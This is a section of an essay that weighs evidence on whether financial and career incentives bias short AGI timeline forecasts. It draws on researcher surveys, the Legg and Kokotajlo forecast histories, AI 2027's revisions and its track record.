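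## Evidence on whether those incentives distort short-timeline forecasts

A motive to predict AGI soon doesn't show that anyone's forecast is too early. We can check for bias with the tests used on economists' forecasts: compare the forecasts of people who joined the field with those of people who didn't, look for forecasts made before the financial incentives existed, and check the direction of revisions and errors.

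### Who chooses to work on general AI

People working toward AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers long before an early date was worth billions. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares published predictions of human-level AI by the predictor's field. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, includes a count of how many fell 10 to 25 years ahead:

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Predictions 10–25 years ahead |
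|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% |

The futurists and "others" together numbered only twelve, so the useful comparison is between the two groups of researchers, whose medians are 18 years apart. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, offers three explanations. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own project will take, they may know more than their colleagues, or people who think AGI is close may be more likely to work on it. She tried to use the distribution of dates to distinguish between these explanations, but each fits it about equally well. She finds it hard to believe, though, that the third explanation, selection, plays no part.

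Each of these explanations could hold even if everyone reported what they believed. AGI was also a small and rather disreputable subject when people made these predictions, so the shares and salaries available in 2026 can't have caused the gap.

The collection has another selection effect. Grace notes that people who volunteer public predictions have shorter timelines than people who answer surveys. This is presumably because someone who expects nothing for a century has little reason to announce it. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. People with no special stake in an early date had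 therefore moved a long way toward those who had one. But the 2023 respondents gave 2116 when asked about automating every occupation, so neither date deserves much confidence.

### Dates just beyond a career

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used 95 predictions made since 1950 to test two theories about self-serving dates. One theory, the Maes-Garreau law, holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

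In a later test, AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between people's age and how many years they expected to wait for AI. If wanting AI to arrive within their own lifetimes had shaped people's forecasts, older people should have predicted a much shorter wait. The near-zero correlation is decent evidence against this kind of wishful thinking, but it doesn't show whether financial incentives distort forecasts.

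The other theory, which is closer to the charge against short-timeline forecasters, is that people predict AI in 15 to 25 years because they can then claim to work on something important, while the prediction can't be proved wrong until late in their careers. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They reported the same pattern among non-experts and concluded that expertise added nothing.

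That comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. The column they had read as "expert" recorded how a person had reached the prediction, and Grace found that some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. When people were sorted by field, AGI researchers chose dates 10 to 25 years ahead twice as often as other AI researchers did. The theory predicts this pattern if AGI researchers have the most to gain, but we would also see it if they sincerely expected AGI in about 20 years.

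The theory doesn't explain today's short timelines, because anyone who forecasts AGI in two or three years risks embarrassment very soon. Older forecasts give some reason for suspicion. In predictions made before 2000, the median date AGI researchers gave was 1988, although AI Impacts warns that these data are noisy.

### What company leaders have said

Few of the company leaders' most important forecasts have reached their target dates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027* that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within about five years, or by roughly 2030.

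In a 2023 podcast, Dario Amodei said that in two or three years a model could seem "basically like a generally well educated human", even after an hour's conversation. That time has passed, and he was broadly right about conversation, though "basically like" is open to interpretation. In February 2025 he wrote that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030".

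One sceptic found it suspicious that these two statements, made about 18 months apart, both put the breakthrough two or three years away. But talking like an educated person is much easier than doing original science, so Amodei could consistently give a later date for the science. To show that he keeps moving the date, critics would have to find different dates for the same ability. His January 2026 phrase, "within a few years", is too vague for that test, and "possibly by 2026 or 2027" can't be proved wrong, so only the 2030 deadline commits him to much.

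The deadline for Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code has passed, and by his own account it held mainly at Anthropic. He seems to have judged the models' ability well but overestimated how quickly other people would adopt them. Karger and colleagues note that he also said in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. It is too early to judge that forecast.

### Forecasts that are older than the incentive

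Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first published his AI forecast before he had a company to promote. In December 2009, as a young academic, he wrote on his blog that human-level AI was most likely to arrive around 2025. His average estimate was 2028 because he also gave some weight to much later dates. He co-founded DeepMind the next year, and Google bought it in 2014. He repeated the forecast at the end of 2011, gave a 50% chance by 2028 in a 2023 interview, and was still close to that date in 2026.

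Legg published his forecast in 2009, so the money he received in 2014 can't have caused it. If company shares were the main cause of short timelines, we would expect his date to have moved closer when he acquired them, but it hardly changed. In 2009, he forecast AGI 19 years ahead, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious. But he didn't keep pushing the date back, so by 2026 his forecast was only about two years from being tested.

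Legg may have founded an AGI company because he already expected AGI, so his case better supports the idea that people choose careers that fit their beliefs than the idea that careers lead them to misreport those beliefs. It doesn't show that his belief was accurate. Google's money may also have made him slower to abandon a date he already held. We hear about Legg partly because his forecast still looks plausible, while people who confidently predicted AGI by 1988 get less attention.

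Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, made most of his shift toward shorter timelines before he worked for an AI company. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median date for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2030 in November 2020. It was 2029 when he joined OpenAI in 2022, and 2027 by the end of that year. The shift from 2029 to 2027 may reflect inside information, new colleagues or that year's public progress.

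He also seems to have acted on the forecast. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need some money within three years, because he saw a 50% chance of AGI by then. People who exaggerate a forecast for an audience don't usually arrange their own finances around it.

### How the *AI 2027* dates moved

The title of *AI 2027* was bolder than its authors' forecasts. When they published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. A forecast's median can fall after its most likely year when the forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 48% after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived doesn't reach 50% until late 2029.

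The authors explained this, but a title reaches more people than a probability distribution does, and almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Kokotajlo later recalled in an online discussion that colleagues had persuaded him the title should be short and include "27". One critic thought this had traded long-term credibility for attention, while a defender doubted that any alternative would have attracted as many readers. Choosing to advertise that number rather than another true one looks like mild exaggeration.

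Over the following year, the two lead forecasters, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, changed their medians in both directions:

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers treated the later dates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* above a story that said autonomous coding had slipped from 2027 to the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, complained that articles like this compared its old most likely year with a new median, and sometimes presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years. The group was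 partly responsible for the confusion because of the title it chose. Still, it was ridiculed for moving the date back, which gave it a reason not to do so.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast earlier again in April 2026 because AI agents had improved at coding faster than it expected. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also mentions that some company researchers were predicting automated AI research even sooner. The forecasters gave these predictions a little weight, but noted that many other researchers expected automation later.

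The largest change came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, and their individual estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

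The forecasters had been too conservative, by their own account, but they are very unlikely to have been protecting a reputation for caution. Their new forecast depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, since METR would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters published quickly because they want companies to pause or slow down, and forecasting an early date helps that case. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the probability of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought the forecasters should have made much of the change months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. If he is right, they had discounted the companies' claims too much.

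Honest forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. By this standard, Lifland had been too slow to shorten his timelines before 2025. His median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have gone in the same direction only one time in 16. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted short timelines because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased toward them or selected for them. Social pressure may have influenced the later revisions, since he attributes part of the move to 2035 to spending time with people who had shorter timelines.

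### What critics found in the model

The original forecast relied partly on METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete. In one version of the model, each doubling of this length took less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time. Then any number of doublings takes at most

5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

in total, and the model predicts AI that can handle tasks of unlimited length on a fixed date. The assumption about the shape of the curve does most of the work, and the current ability of AI does much less.

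The blogger titotal criticised this curve in detail in 2025. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response to the critique, reports that its author had already set the probability of such growth to about zero in the code because it looked suspicious. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the modellers rejected most of the objections but admitted some mistakes, and they paid titotal $500 for finding them. Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 partly because of corrections to the model. The team had also published a graph with a curve steeper than the model's central forecast. Both problems made AGI look closer, as one would expect if the forecasts were biased, but two mistakes are too few to establish a pattern.

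The project also published a dissenting forecast from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines. FutureSearch predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

By August 2026, the group had three methods for predicting when AI would automate coding, and all gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the same people had chosen the inputs for each method. The AI Futures Project conceded in a note that the authors might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and that Lifland had seen some results before he set his inputs. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be.

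### Reluctance to sound alarmist

People who expect AGI soon sometimes hold back too. In *Import AI 405*, published in March 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he wanted to be "more forthright" about his belief that powerful AI would arrive soon, probably before the end of the presidential term. He had so far recommended only policies that would be useful whether it arrived in 2030 or 2040, such as better monitoring of the economy. He thought these would almost certainly not be enough if it arrived in 2026 or 2027, but he worried about stronger measures, including compulsory testing of models before release. If people like him dramatised dangers that then failed to appear, they might look like Chicken Little, and the public might ignore later warnings.

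Clark, who owned a large stake in an AI company, had the same fear that critics attribute to economists. But he was hesitating over what to recommend, and he stated his timeline in the same newsletter. Those measures would also have required time and money from Anthropic, so his caution may have served the company as well as his reputation.

Employment can also limit what a forecaster says in public. Kokotajlo wrote a well-regarded forecast of AI progress up to 2026 and promised a sequel. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that OpenAI then hired him, that he was not free to speculate much in public while he worked there, and that the sequel appeared only after he left. The company's rules kept a forecast with very short timelines out of public view during those years, which is the opposite of what we would expect if OpenAI simply wanted its staff to promote early dates.

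### Company staff and everyone else

The most direct test would compare what AI company employees say confidentially with what their leaders say in public. Karger and colleagues' survey included 27 such employees, whose median forecast for growth up to 2030 was about 2.5% a year, the same as the economists'. Murphy and colleagues also found that most forecasts on their expert panel fell far short of the lab leaders' warnings. Differences between the panel's industry staff, academic computer scientists and economists were statistically small.

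The leaders may be exaggerating, and staff whose names won't appear may feel free to be more moderate. But leaders also see more unreleased research, and a person who expects AI to change everything is more likely to found an AI company than to take an ordinary job in one. The employees who had time for an eight-hour survey may not have been typical. Still, their answers count against the idea that owning shares or working among believers is enough to produce an extreme economic forecast.

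In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers described company offices where people are encouraged to discuss automating AI research, and universities where talking about an intelligence explosion is professionally risky. Company researchers said that "deep believers" tended to leave academia for the labs. One said that sceptical arguments from two and four years earlier "just turned out to be false". Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to overpromise because they answer to investors instead of reviewers. These accounts support three explanations: the professional penalty for predicting rapid change that economists' critics describe, the reward for predicting it that AI companies' critics describe, and the movement of believers from academia to companies. They don't show how much each contributes.

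### Errors in both directions

If short-timeline forecasters mainly exaggerated, events should keep arriving later than they predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their scenario against the first nine months:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
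| Date of the first $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Overall, they estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. They could have reported 75% or 84% by averaging the individual predictions differently, but considered those figures worse indicators. By August 2026, with more data, they estimated 70–90%. AI progress was therefore slower than in the scenario, but much closer to it than to a stall.

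The authors predicted people's reactions less accurately. They had expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026 and give them priority for computing power, but saw no sign that it had. Their largest numerical error was in a survey measure of public attention to AI, which hadn't risen as predicted.

Ege Erdil, a forecaster with long timelines who debated Kokotajlo in November 2023, made the opposite kind of error. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, he said he had expected AI to take about twice as long as it did to approach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had also thought that leading AI companies might take ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. By the time of the podcast, Erdil had shortened his timeline for AI that can do any remote job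 from 40 years to 30, and revenue growth had influenced him most. He did not shorten it further because he still saw much slower progress in the everyday competence that most work requires.

Forecasters with short timelines have mostly been right that AI would soon write software and help with research, just as domain experts came closer than superforecasters to the AI results in the 2022 tournament. These forecasters have been less reliable on dates. Their economic record is mixed: *AI 2027* slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, while Amodei overestimated how quickly programmers outside his company would hand their work to AI. It is too early to check the much larger predictions, of mass unemployment or growth above 10% a year, so we don't yet know whether the people who made them know more about the economy than economists do.
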